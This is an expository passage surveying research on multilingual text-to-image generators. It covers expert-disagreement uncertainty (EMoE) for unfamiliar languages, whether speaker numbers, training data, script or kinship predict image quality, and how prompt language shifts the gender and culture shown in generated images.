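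Berry and colleagues classify the step from the third quarter to the fourth as a very large effect, with a standardised size of 1.18, which they calculated by dividing the difference of 0.19 points by a spread of 0.16. That spread probably describes averages over many images, because the CLIP scores of individual images commonly vary by several points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 3, the difference between the lowest and highest quarters is small, at about 0.12 standard deviations. EMoE would therefore be of little use for predicting which of two ordinary English prompts will produce the better image.

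Prompts with lower uncertainty also tended to be longer. The English prompts with the lowest uncertainty averaged 53.1 characters and those with the highest 51.9. In Finnish the difference was larger, at 54.9 against 48.0. Longer prompts may give the model more information, even in an unfamiliar language. But length can't explain much of the difference in uncertainty between the two languages, since the Finnish prompts were on average only about one and a half characters shorter than the English ones.

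### Finnish prompts and the word "pizza"

The contrast between languages is much larger. The Finnish prompts, whose average CLIP score was 16.41 against 31.39 for English, had an average uncertainty of 0.48, compared with 0.37 in English. (These values have no natural unit and are meaningful only in comparison with others from the same model.)

The Finnish and English uncertainty values overlap a good deal, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.14. Berry and colleagues measured how well uncertainty separates the two languages with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Finnish prompt has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one. The AUROC was 0.739, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so the English prompt had the higher uncertainty in about a quarter of such pairs. The teddy-bear sentence, at 0.38 in English and 0.83 in Finnish, differs far more between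 the languages than most prompts do.

Language-identification software can already tell Finnish from English almost perfectly, so EMoE is more interesting if it can show which prompts a model handles badly within a language. The word "pizza" provides some evidence that it can. If uncertainty were unrelated to the word, about 25% of the prompts containing it would fall into the quarter with the lowest uncertainty. In Finnish, 46.7% did, compared with 21.5% in English, where "pizza" is no more familiar than the words around it.

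Images from Finnish "pizza" prompts, such as one about a person cutting a square pizza with a big knife, also matched their text visibly better than images from random Finnish prompts. However, the four experts can agree on a pizza and still leave out the knife, so low uncertainty may mean that the model has recognised one important word rather than the whole sentence.

Within English, images from more uncertain prompts looked slightly worse. Finnish prompts had higher uncertainty than English ones, but their images had a higher Aesthetic Score, so the extra uncertainty can't simply reflect worse-looking images. This fits the reading of EMoE as a measure of unfamiliarity.

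### Twenty-five languages

Berry and colleagues then translated 1,000 prompts into 23 more languages and compared each language's average uncertainty with its average CLIP score. The correlation was −0.79, so images generally matched their prompts less well in languages with higher uncertainty. A straight-line fit accounts for about 62% of the variation in CLIP score between languages. With ImageReward in place of the CLIP score, the correlation was −0.73.

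This is the best evidence for EMoE as a measure of language bias. An average over 1,000 prompts is much more reliable than a value for one. Individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.19, so the average has a margin of error of only about 0.01, while English and Finnish are 0.11 apart. A developer could use these averages to find the languages in which a model most needs more data, without generating or scoring any images.

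The strength of the relation is less certain because it is based on only 25 languages. By the usual formula, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.57 and −0.90. The languages are also not independent examples. European languages, which mostly share an alphabet and many words with English, generally did better than the others. This difference between the two groups could produce a strong overall correlation even if uncertainty did little to predict how languages ranked within each group.

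Errors in the machine translations could make the correlation between uncertainty and CLIP score look weaker or stronger than it is. A fluent mistranslation lowers the CLIP score but may not raise the uncertainty, since the model may handle the wrong word well, and this would weaken the correlation. A garbled translation could worsen both measures and make the correlation look stronger. Proficient speakers would have to check the prompts to establish which effect is larger.

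### Other reasons why experts might disagree

The theoretical case for EMoE comes from Bayesian statistics. Sampling models from the posterior means drawing them at random from all those that could explain the training data, with the more plausible ones drawn more often. The variance of the sampled models' predictions estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the estimate improves with more models. Berry and colleagues state that their experts are not such samples and that the theory only motivates their method.

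People chose and published these four models because they produce images in different styles. Even for a perfectly familiar prompt, a model for photographs and a model for anime should produce different pictures, and some of that difference may already appear in the mid-block. This could be why the average for English is as high as 0.37, about three quarters of the Finnish value. Differences in style would add to the uncertainty of every prompt and make the uncertainty due to missing data harder to detect.

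Models can also agree because they lack the same information. All four experts descend from Stable Diffusion, so they share much of their training. If none of them has learned a Finnish word, they may all produce the same frequent content, as Midjourney did when it drew default images. DECU's five versions started from different random values, which makes such agreement less likely.

The experts may disagree more about Finnish because their developers trained them further on mostly English captions. That training would keep their responses to English fairly similar, since the pictures of a bear all show a bear. It would not do the same for vectors that rarely came up, so the experts' responses to those could diverge. Nobody has tested this explanation. *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* deliberately varied the amount of data, whereas the EMoE study compared languages that differ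 in script, vocabulary and grammar as well as in the amount of training data.

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) uses a similar measure in language models and proves that it is zero only when all the selected experts produce the same output. This confirms that the formula measures disagreement, but experiments are still needed to determine whether missing data caused the disagreement.

Berry and colleagues also tested EMoE with a less varied group of experts. They replaced the four models with versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion itself, which have no deliberate differences in style, and uncertainty was still related to the CLIP score. It made little difference whether they took the vectors before or after the mid-block, or at which denoising step they measured. Using the denoiser's final output instead of the mid-block worked less well, as did using only two or three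 experts.

All these checks used the 40,000 English prompts, where the effect is very small. Using two or three experts counted as worse because the quarter with the lowest uncertainty had a lower CLIP score than the second quarter. Even with four experts, those two quarters differ by just 0.03 points. The checks are therefore weak evidence about which settings best detect unfamiliar languages.

Expert variance has had mixed results in tests outside image generation. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) combined one expert for city streets and one for motorways in a model that labels every pixel of a traffic scene. On unfamiliar kinds of scenes, the variance between the experts was a consistently worse guide to the model's accuracy than predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the combined prediction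 spreads over the possible labels. Expert variance did best when the researchers corrupted familiar images with noise, blur and similar faults.

### DECU and gating entropy on the same prompts

Berry and colleagues compared EMoE with DECU on both tests. DECU separated Finnish from English less clearly, and within English it did not reliably assign low uncertainty to the prompts whose images matched them best. DECU measures disagreement in the denoiser's output, and EMoE also performed worse when disagreement was measured there.

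Their other comparison was with gating entropy, which measures how undecided the gate is between the experts. If the gate gives expert i the weight wᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ.

With four experts, the entropy of the weights ranges from 0, when one expert gets all the weight, to ln 4 (about 1.39), when all get the same. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. *GEMINUS* (2025), a paper on automated driving, divides the entropy by its maximum so that it always ranges from 0 to 1, and treats a high value as a sign of an ambiguous traffic scene.

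Gating entropy also separated the two languages less clearly than EMoE, which is unsurprising because nobody trained the gate to recognise unfamiliar prompts. It compares the encoded prompt with short descriptions of the experts, such as "cinematic, portrait, photograph" for the one that specialises in realism, and gives more weight to experts with more similar descriptions. An English prompt about teddy bears may suit all four styles equally and get a high entropy, although every expert can draw it. Entropy may also be low for a Finnish prompt whose words no expert has learned, if the prompt happens to resemble one of the descriptions.

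Gating entropy has done poorly elsewhere too. In the traffic scenes of Pavlitska and colleagues, it was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. *Variational Routing* (2026) describes it as the standard baseline for measuring a gate's uncertainty in language models, but *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that other signals from the gate consistently detected unfamiliar text better. Gating entropy can be low even when the chosen expert isn't useful for the input.

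### Newer and closed generators

EMoE requires access to the experts' separate outputs inside the denoiser. Users of a commercial system such as GPT-Image-2 receive only the finished image, so they can't use EMoE. The company that runs the system could, but only if its generator has suitable experts.

Some recent generators do contain mixtures of experts, though of a different kind. *SAGE* (2026) describes how developers use them to enlarge diffusion transformers, the type of denoiser that has largely replaced the U-Net, in one case to 16.5 billion parameters. A transformer has no mid-block in which to measure the variance. Its experts are also trained together and divide the work, so their outputs may differ for that reason. Berry and colleagues tested only mixtures of early Stable Diffusion models, and there is no evidence yet that expert disagreement identifies the languages that the leading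 generators of 2026 handle badly.

Other early warning signals do work on newer models. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when FLUX.1 was about to leave out an object, attention to that object's word was spread thinly across the image in the first few steps. They trained a small network to predict final image quality from these attention patterns, and its predictions correlated with measured quality at more than 0.7 on several generators, including FLUX.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. A poorly encoded Finnish word might well produce the same thin spread, but the study did not compare languages. The method also requires access to the generator's internals and training on images already scored with another measure.

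Franchi and colleagues' method, PUNC, can be used on closed systems because it needs only the prompt and the finished image. A vision-language model describes the image, and PUNC compares that description with the prompt. It measures epistemic uncertainty by recall, the share of the prompt's content that appears in the description, which falls when the generator hasn't learned a concept. It measures aleatoric uncertainty by precision, the share of the description that the prompt asked for, which falls when a vague prompt leaves the generator to fill in the details.

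Averaged over four generators, recall had an AUROC of 0.91 for distinguishing prompts about microscope images from ordinary prompts, 0.89 for satellite and aerial images, and only 0.57 for textures. The tests were mainly in English. A Finnish prompt and an English description share almost no words, so comparing them would require translating one first.

Comparing two images generated from the same prompt is even simpler, but it worked badly. With a standard measure of visual similarity, the AUROC was between 0.24 and 0.41 for the three unfamiliar subjects. Values below 0.5 mean that the two images tended to be more alike for unfamiliar prompts than for ordinary ones. This may be partly because microscope images and textures look alike anyway, but a generator can also produce similar images repeatedly without having learned what the prompt means.

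Disagreement can also be measured within a single model. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) compared six methods, and one of the best was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network several times with different parts randomly switched off. It needs no extra training if the developers trained the model with dropout. The study judged correctness by comparing the generated anatomy with the true anatomy, so its results may not carry over to Finnish captions.

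### Warning users or stopping early

EMoE produces its uncertainty estimate during the first of 25 denoising steps. If the uncertainty is high, a service could stop there and ask the user to rephrase the prompt, or translate it and start again. Running four paths through one step takes at most about as much work as four ordinary steps, so stopping would avoid most of the computation for an image that is likely to be wrong. However, the experts take up memory, and Segmind reports that its larger four-expert mixture needs 24 gigabytes on the graphics card.

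Any threshold the service chose would be a compromise, because the values for English and Finnish prompts overlap. If the values in both languages followed a normal distribution, a threshold that flags one in ten English prompts would flag only a little over a third of the Finnish ones, and the rest would go through without a warning. A lower threshold would catch more Finnish prompts but also interrupt more English speakers whose images would have been fine.

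Users also need to know what a warning means before they can act on it. An uncertainty of 0.48 is not a 48% chance of failure, and *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) cautions that uncertainty scores from mixtures of experts are not guaranteed to correspond to probabilities. A developer could measure how often images fail at each level of uncertainty by having people judge a sample. The sample would need to include prompts in every language the service supports, because the same score might accompany a good image in Spanish and a bad one in Hindi.

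## Does the number of speakers predict image quality?

A developer who can't measure a model's uncertainty in every language might use the number of speakers as a simpler guide. Berry and colleagues plotted their 25 languages by average uncertainty and CLIP score, and marked how many native speakers each had. Languages with more native speakers generally had lower uncertainty and higher CLIP scores.

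The number of speakers could plausibly predict image quality. People write web pages and caption pictures in the languages they speak, so a language with more speakers should supply more training examples. If the relation were reliable, speaker numbers would be a useful predictor, because estimates exist for almost every language, while developers rarely disclose their training data.

However, the plot is weak evidence for this. The correlation of −0.79 is between uncertainty and CLIP score. Berry and colleagues report no coefficient for the number of speakers, which the plot shows only as point size.

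### A rank correlation for six languages

The results of *PaMuk-Bench* allow a small independent check. If n is the number of languages and d is the difference between a language's rank by speakers and its rank by score, the Spearman correlation between the two is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Rough speaker counts are enough because only the order of the languages matters. The figure for Hindi, 528.3 million native speakers, comes from *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages* (Mittal, Sudan and colleagues, 2024). The other counts are rounded estimates. The scores are for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

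| Language | Native speakers (millions) | Rank by speakers | CLIP score | Rank by score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528 | 1 | 7.35 | 5 | 16 |
| Arabic | over 350 | 2 | 6.75 | 6 | 16 |
| French | 80 | 3 | 25.08 | 1 | 4 |
| Italian | 65 | 4 | 23.48 | 2 | 4 |
| Romanian | 24 | 5 | 18.97 | 4 | 1 |
| Danish | 6 | 6 | 19.37 | 3 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 50, so ρ = 1 − 300/210 = −0.43. In this sample, languages with more speakers tended to do worse.

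The correlation depends on who counts as a speaker. India's census groups many related languages under Hindi. A narrower count puts Hindi behind Arabic and changes the correlation to −0.49. Arabic speakers are harder to count because the prompts are in Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn at school rather than at home. If we treat it as having no native speakers, Arabic drops to last place and the correlation becomes +0.37. Including second-language speakers as well restores the order in the table.

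Among the four languages written in Latin letters, the correlation is +0.80, since only Danish and Romanian are out of order. Adding Hindi and Arabic reverses the sign because they have by far the most speakers and by far the lowest scores. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within a group disappears or reverses when the sample includes another group.

Neither correlation is statistically significant. If the six scores were shuffled at random, about one shuffle in five would give a correlation of −0.43 or lower. With four languages, four of the 24 possible orders give +0.80 or higher.

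Romanisation doesn't explain the negative result, since Arabic and Hindi also came last on the two generators that received them in their original scripts.

### Other sets of languages

Three other studies have scores for enough languages to repeat the calculation. Xing and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α untranslated prompts in 11 languages. *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (Saxon and Wang, 2023) scored six languages besides English on the CoCo-CroLa benchmark. Mittal and colleagues tested Indian languages by having a captioning model describe each image and measuring how similar the description was to the English prompt. DALL-E 3 scored 65.7% with English prompts and 64.2% with Hindi ones, while Stable Diffusion fell from 64.5% to 7.4%.

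| Languages | Generator | All languages | Latin script only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian, Romanian | Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-Sigma | −0.43 | 0.80 |
| The same six | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.49 | 0.80 |
| The same six | Scale-RAE | −0.43 | 1.00 |
| Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | about −0.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
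| The same eleven | PixArt-α | about −0.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Chinese, German, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Spanish | Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.37 | too few |
| 24 languages of India | DALL-E 3 | 0.61 | none |
| The same 24 | Stable Diffusion | −0.13 | none |

(The ranges reflect the fact that French and German have similar numbers of native speakers, so either could rank higher.)

Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on which languages are sampled. Saxon and Wang's six languages include Hebrew, which has few speakers, its own script and the lowest score. The only small language in *PaMuk-Bench* is Danish, which is related to English and uses the Latin script. A sample with many small languages in non-Latin scripts would tend to give a positive correlation, while one with many large languages in non-Latin scripts would tend to give a negative one.

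The strongest evidence that the number of speakers predicts image quality comes from DALL-E 3. With 24 languages, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the correlation mostly reflects a gap between large and small languages. The 14 languages with at least 13 million speakers averaged 58.8%, and the ten smaller ones averaged 44.6%. Within these groups, the correlation is only 0.31 for the larger languages and −0.03 for the smaller ones. The smaller languages' scores may also be too low, because all the prompts were machine-translated, probably less accurately in those languages.

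Stable Diffusion shows no relation between number of speakers and image quality because it did badly in all 24 languages. Its scores ranged from 6.3% to 11.3%, and with only 40 prompts per language, most of the differences are probably noise.

DALL-E 3's scores also partly reflect the language model that normally rewrites its prompts. That model was probably trained on far more text in Bengali than in Bodo, so the scores would correlate with the number of speakers even if the image generator was trained on hardly any captions in either language.

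### The share of training data

On this explanation, the number of speakers matters only because languages with more speakers usually have more data. The evidence for data is somewhat better than the evidence for speakers, though much of it comes from related tasks. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) tests how well models match images with texts in many languages. Averaged over the models, performance correlated with the amount of web text in a language (0.56), its number of Wikipedia articles (0.53) and its similarity to English (0.46). These values are too close to show that data matters much more than similarity to English. Data also didn't always predict performance. Models with SigLIP 2, a widely used text encoder, did worse in Japanese, although Japanese has a great deal of text online.

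Image quality in a language depends more on the data developers use to train the generator than on the data that exists. Russian has more image-text pairs in *LAION-5B* than any other language except English. Yet in the test by Xing and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got its lowest score, 23.0, with Russian prompts. The images scored 37.4 when the generator received English translations of the same prompts, so the scoring model was not the cause. Chinese prompts scored 26.6 and Spanish prompts scored 34.2, although the two languages have almost equal shares of the collection. Stable Diffusion's developers did not train it on most of the Russian and Chinese captions.

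*PaMuk-Bench* comes closer to a controlled test. It trained each generator further on the same prompts in each of the six languages, roughly 8,000 per language, to reproduce what the original model did with the English version. Before this training, Scale-RAE's scores ranged from 11.4 in Hindi to 23.5 in French. Afterwards, they were all between 25.0 and 25.9. With equal amounts of new data, Danish and Hindi scored almost the same, although Hindi has a hundred times as many speakers.

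Training on equal data did not have the same effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which then scored 25.8 in French but only 18.6 in Hindi and 17.4 in Arabic. The same number of new examples helps more when the encoder already handles the language. Scale-RAE started with a multilingual encoder and received prompts in their original scripts, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 had neither advantage.

### Script, shared words and kinship

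The correlations for India suggest that related languages matter too. Dogri has about 2.5 million native speakers, but DALL-E 3 scored 59.8% with Dogri prompts, ahead of Telugu (55.3%) and Tamil (54.0%), which have 81 million and 69 million native speakers. Dogri is related to Hindi and uses the same script, Devanagari. Even Sanskrit, with about 20,000 native speakers, reached 51.2%. It has a large literature and has given Hindi many of its words. DALL-E 3 scored 10.9% with Santali, which has 7.3 million speakers but no close relative among the large languages and a script that hardly any other language uses.

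Some pairs of languages help to separate script from kinship:

| Pair | What differs most | DALL-E 3 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Urdu | Script, number of speakers | 64.2% and 64.0% |
| Dogri and Bodo | Kinship with Hindi | 59.8% and 28.9% |
| Manipuri in Bengali and Meitei script | Script | 35.2% and 11.2% |

Everyday Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same language in different scripts, and their scores are practically equal, so a different script is no obstacle if the model has learned from plenty of text in it. Bodo shares Hindi's script but belongs to the Sino-Tibetan family, and it scored less than half as much as Dogri, so a familiar script isn't enough for a high score. The same software translated the Dogri and Bodo prompts, though it may have translated Bodo less well.

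Manipuri seems to show the effect of script most directly, because both rows use the same language. However, different software translated the two versions, which may explain part of the gap. The effect may also come from training data, since a model may have learned from much less text in the Meitei script than in the Bengali script.

Indonesian is a useful test on generators trained mainly on English because it isn't related to English but uses Latin letters and has borrowed many European words. CoCo-CroLa compared images on a scale where identical ones would score 100. Indonesian averaged 42 across nine generators, while Chinese and Japanese each averaged 38, even though they have more native speakers and more captioned pictures online. Script or shared words must have outweighed both advantages. Saxon and Wang also found that if a model could draw a concept from its Spanish word, it could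 often draw it from the Indonesian or German word, while results in Spanish and Japanese agreed less.

Sharing words with English seems to help a language more than being related to English, as the comparison of French with Danish suggested. Polish uses Latin letters but shares fewer words with English, and it scored 24.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the test by Xing and colleagues, about the same as Arabic.

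### The developer's choice of languages

A language's rank changes when developers train for it, which is the best evidence that image quality doesn't depend on a fixed property of the language. CogView 2, a Chinese generator trained on Chinese captions, scored 62 with Chinese prompts in Saxon and Wang's test and between 37 and 42 with prompts in the other languages, with English last. The comparison favours Chinese, because the reference images for this model came from Chinese prompts. But when Saxon and Wang compared the images with the English word instead, Chinese prompts still scored higher than English ones, 25 to 20.

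AltDiffusion is a version of Stable Diffusion 2 adapted to several other languages, including Chinese and Japanese but not Hebrew or Indonesian. Comparing the two models therefore gives a before and after for the adaptation.

| Prompt language | Stable Diffusion 2 | AltDiffusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 31 | 55 | +24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 55 | +21 |
| Hebrew | 29 | 38 | +9 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 43 | +6 |
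| English | 76 | 64 | −12 |

Only the training changed. The number of speakers, the scripts and the languages' distance from English stayed the same, and the two chosen languages gained far more than the others. The smaller gains in Hebrew and Indonesian may come from related text in the encoder's earlier training. They may also come from changes in the reference images, which were generated from English prompts.

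Xing and colleagues tested a later version of AltDiffusion in 85 languages. Seventeen languages scored above 36, and the next highest, Corsican, scored 34.0. Sixteen of the seventeen are among the developers' 18 training languages. The other, Galician, is closely related to Portuguese, which is one of the training languages. Bengali, with more than 200 million speakers, scored 30.1, while Dutch, with about 25 million, scored 37.9.

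The scores in this table aren't comparable enough across languages to test the effect of the number of speakers, despite the large sample. A multilingual version of CLIP apparently scored each image against the prompt in its own language, so a difference between Bengali and Dutch may come partly from the scorer. Comparing two generators in the same language avoids most of that problem, because the scorer and the text stay the same. Xing and colleagues' own system, MuLan, uses an encoder aligned through captions in many languages.

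| Language | Native speakers | MuLan | AltDiffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528 million | 36.9 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Indonesian | tens of millions | 35.7 | 31.5 | 4.1 |
| Danish | 6 million | 36.3 | 31.8 | 4.5 |
| Hebrew | 5 million | 38.5 | 26.8 | 11.7 |

Of the four languages, Hebrew has the highest score with MuLan and the lowest with AltDiffusion, so no fact about Hebrew alone can explain both results. The gap between the models happens to grow as the number of speakers shrinks, but Persian is an exception. AltDiffusion trails MuLan by 9.6 points in Persian, even though Persian has more than ten times as many speakers as Danish. Hindi shows no gap because AltDiffusion's developers included it.

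### How to separate the remaining explanations

In existing results, the number of speakers does not reliably predict image quality across scripts, and developers can change a language's rank by training for it. These results can't separate the effects of training data, script and words shared with English, because European languages tend to have all three advantages. The positive correlation within Latin-script languages is ambiguous for the same reason. French has more speakers than Danish, but it also has more captions and shares more words with English.

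A regression could separate these factors if it included enough languages. For each language on a given generator, it would estimate

score = a + b₁ log(speakers) + b₂ log(captions) + b₃ script + b₄ shared words + b₅ target.

Here "captions" is the number of captioned pictures in that language in the generator's training data, and "target" is 1 if the developers trained for the language and 0 otherwise. Because of the logarithms, an increase from 1 million to 10 million speakers counts as much as an increase from 10 million to 100 million. If b₁ fell to about zero once the captions were included, the number of speakers would matter only through the data they produce. If b₁ stayed clearly positive, something else about widely spoken languages would have to contribute, such as better translations of the test prompts.

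Testing five predictors would require at least about 50 languages, including some that have only some of the usual advantages, such as Javanese and Norwegian. Hausa has a similar mix to Javanese, and Estonian to Norwegian. The 85 translations by Xing and colleagues would be a good start if speakers checked them and the researchers scored the images against the English originals. Related languages would need to be grouped by family, since Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are hardly three independent examples. It would be harder to find a generator whose developers have published how many captions it was trained on in each language.

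Even a good regression could miss a hidden cause, so a controlled training experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could break the usual link between speakers and data by training the same generator several times on the same pictures, with 1 million Javanese and 10 million Norwegian captions in one run and the reverse in another. If only the amount of data mattered, the two languages' image quality scores would swap. If Norwegian still did better with equal numbers of captions, that would suggest its similarity to English helps. Replacing Norwegian with Finnish, which has about as many speakers and the same alphabet but is unrelated to English, would test that directly. Training on the same Hindi captions, once in Devanagari and once in Latin letters, would isolate the effect of script.

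The text encoder would have to be trained from scratch in every run, because a pretrained one would already have learned far more Norwegian than Javanese. This makes the experiment expensive, but much of the code and data it needs already exists. *NeoBabel* comes with its code and 124 million image-text pairs in English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. Researchers could vary the amounts of Dutch and Hindi in that collection without gathering new images.

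## How the people and cultures shown change with the prompt language

Even with equal training data in every language, a generator would not draw the same people, because languages differ in what a writer has to specify. The English word "doctor" becomes "Doktorin" for a woman and "Doktor" for a man in German, but "Doktor" is also used when the person's gender is unknown or unimportant, which is called the generic masculine. The generator therefore receives the same word whether the writer means a man or a doctor of any gender.

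In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) gave MultiFusion, a multilingual generator, both versions of a doctor prompt with the same starting noise. The two portraits were almost identical except for the doctor's apparent gender. In another test, the English word "lawyer" produced an image of a woman, while its German translation, in the generic masculine, produced an image of a man.

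### Gender in nine languages

Friedrich and colleagues built the MAGBIG benchmark to measure how common such shifts are. It contains 3,630 prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives such as "ambitious". Native speakers corrected the machine-translated prompts. Five of the benchmark's nine languages (Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish) mark gender on nouns for people. English and Japanese mark it only on pronouns, and Chinese and Korean do not mark it at all. In the five languages with gendered nouns, the standard occupation prompts use the generic masculine, and a second set uses the feminine.

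MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina 2 each produced 100 portraits per prompt, more than 1.8 million in total. An image classifier then labelled every face as male or female. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a sample of generated faces, though it has no category for anyone else. If p is the share of women among the images for one prompt, the skew over N prompts is the mean absolute deviation,

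MAD = (1/N) Σ |p − 0.5|.

The mean absolute deviation (MAD) from an equal gender split runs from 0, when every prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, to 0.5, when every prompt gives only one gender. If 10% of a model's accountants and 95% of its nurses are women, the deviations are 0.40 and 0.45, so the MAD is 0.425. If the formula kept the signs, −0.40 and +0.45 would nearly cancel, and the model would look balanced. Deciding the gender in each of 100 images by coin flip would give a MAD of about 0.04 by chance, and the researchers used a more generous chance level that works out to about 0.08.

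All five models produced images that were clearly more skewed by gender than chance would explain. In the two models that the researchers checked for the direction of the skew, men were usually the majority in more than half of the occupations. The amount of skew varied between languages, but not in line with their grammar. MultiFusion was much more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages use the generic masculine. Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender, but prompts in those languages also produced skewed images.

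A low MAD can be misleading. MultiFusion does not officially support Arabic or Japanese, and AltDiffusion does not support German. When each model was prompted in a language it does not support, the gender skew fell close to chance, but the images also matched their prompts much less closely, and some prompts took thousands of attempts to yield 100 faces. An even split between men and women in these cases shows only that the occupation had little influence on the image.

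### What grammar adds

Grammatical gender can change many images without changing the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from an even split of men and women. Suppose that 80% of a model's accountants are men and 95% of its nurses are women, which gives deviations of 0.30 and 0.45. If masculine nouns raise the share of men by 20 percentage points in both jobs, the deviations become 0.50 and 0.25. The average is still 0.375, although a fifth of the images now show a man instead of a woman.

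*Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) is a better test because it separates grammar from stereotype, using 200 nouns in French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish whose grammatical gender contradicts the usual stereotype. French "une sentinelle" (a guard), for example, is feminine, though most people would picture a man. DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro generated images for each noun and its English and Chinese translations.

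With masculine nouns, 73% of the people shown were men, compared with 22% for the English translations. Feminine nouns had little effect, with 38% women compared with about 35% for English. (The paper's summary gives 28% for English, but the results for the individual models average 35%.) Compared with Chinese translations, feminine nouns raised the share of women by 18 points. Saeed and colleagues suspect that developers have worked harder to reduce gender bias in English, which would make the difference between feminine nouns and English translations smaller, but their data can't confirm this.

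DALL-E 3 responded least to masculine nouns, and German feminine nouns even lowered the share of women in its images from 53% to 25%. This may be because DALL-E 3 rewrote every prompt in English when *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* tested it in January 2025. Nouns lose their grammatical gender in English, and the rewriting model may then add a gender of its own.

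Some of the masculine effect may come from differences in meaning between the paired words. Saeed and colleagues pair English "gossip", which can mean a person, with German "Tratsch", which means only the talk. The prompts also repeat the gender in articles and adjectives, so the noun is not the only signal. The effect is still hard to dismiss, because it appeared in all 15 combinations of language and model and held for occupations alone.

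A masculine noun can worsen or reduce a model's gender imbalance, depending on which gender the model already tends to draw. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports that six open models drew every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men. For the study's other hospital roles, Qwen-Image leaned heavily towards men and FLUX.1-dev mostly towards women. A masculine noun would therefore tend to increase the imbalance in Qwen-Image and reduce it in FLUX.1-dev.

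### Gender-neutral wording

Friedrich and colleagues tried two ways to avoid the generic masculine. One was to describe the work instead of naming the job, so "accountant" became "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". This reduced the gender skew on average but left it far above chance. Rewording has limits because the models still produce stereotyped images in English, Chinese and Korean, where most job titles are already neutral.

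The descriptions also made the images match the occupation slightly less well. All five models needed more attempts to produce 100 visible faces, with MultiFusion's median rising from 109 to 122 and Lumina 2's from 100 to 105. The prompts asked for a face, but a description of an activity often produced a whole scene with a small figure at work, which matters much more for a portrait than for a magazine illustration.

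The other approach was the German gender star, which joins both forms in one word, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer. Using the star often changed the person shown from a man to a woman but rarely the reverse. This is because the tokeniser splits the word into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending. The stem and ending together spell "Juristin", the ordinary word for a female lawyer. The star is rare in training text and adds little, so the encoder receives something close to the feminine form. The overall skew was slightly lower than with either the masculine noun or the description.

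Prompts with explicitly feminine nouns produced almost only images of women, even for jobs for which the models otherwise showed men. The models can evidently draw a female firefighter, but they seldom do unless the prompt specifies one.

### When the language overrides the nationality

A prompt's language can affect the culture shown in an image as well as the gender of the people in it. CulText2I, a study that Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues first released in 2023, translated parts of prompts into ten languages. *SoS* cites it as evidence that a prompt and its translation can produce very different images, often with stereotypes tied to the language. *SoS* also describes an experiment by Struppek and colleagues in which replacing a single letter with a lookalike from another script added elements of the culture that uses that script.

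*SoS*, short for "surface over semantics", measures what happens when the language and the content point to different cultures. If someone asks for "a German person" in Finnish, the semantics are German and the surface is Finnish. The score for an image with the vector e is

SoS = cos(e, m_c) − cos(e, m_l),

where m_c is the average vector of all images of that identity, whatever the prompt language, and m_l is the average vector of all images from prompts in that language, whatever the identity. If the image has a similarity of 0.62 to the average German image and 0.68 to the average image from Finnish prompts, its score is −0.06. A negative score means that the language had the stronger influence.

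The study used 171 identities in English and 13 other languages, with nine prompts per identity and seven models, for a total of about 150,000 images. Six of the models had a negative average, from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. AltDiffusion averaged 0.05, so it mostly followed the named identity, except in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not trained it for.

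Each of the six models also had a "strong" tendency to follow the prompt language in two to six languages. A tendency counted as "strong" if the model's median score in that language was in the lowest quarter of all such medians, so some combinations of model and language had to qualify. However, these were spread across all six models, when they could all have come from one or two weak ones.

The researchers had a vision-language model describe the images and looked for words that were unusually common for one prompt language. Finnish prompts often led to snowy forests, and one version of Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68% of its images for Finnish prompts. For Amharic prompts, the descriptions of more than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images included words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". AltDiffusion drew a sari in more than 16% of its images for Hindi prompts, whichever nationality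 the prompt named.

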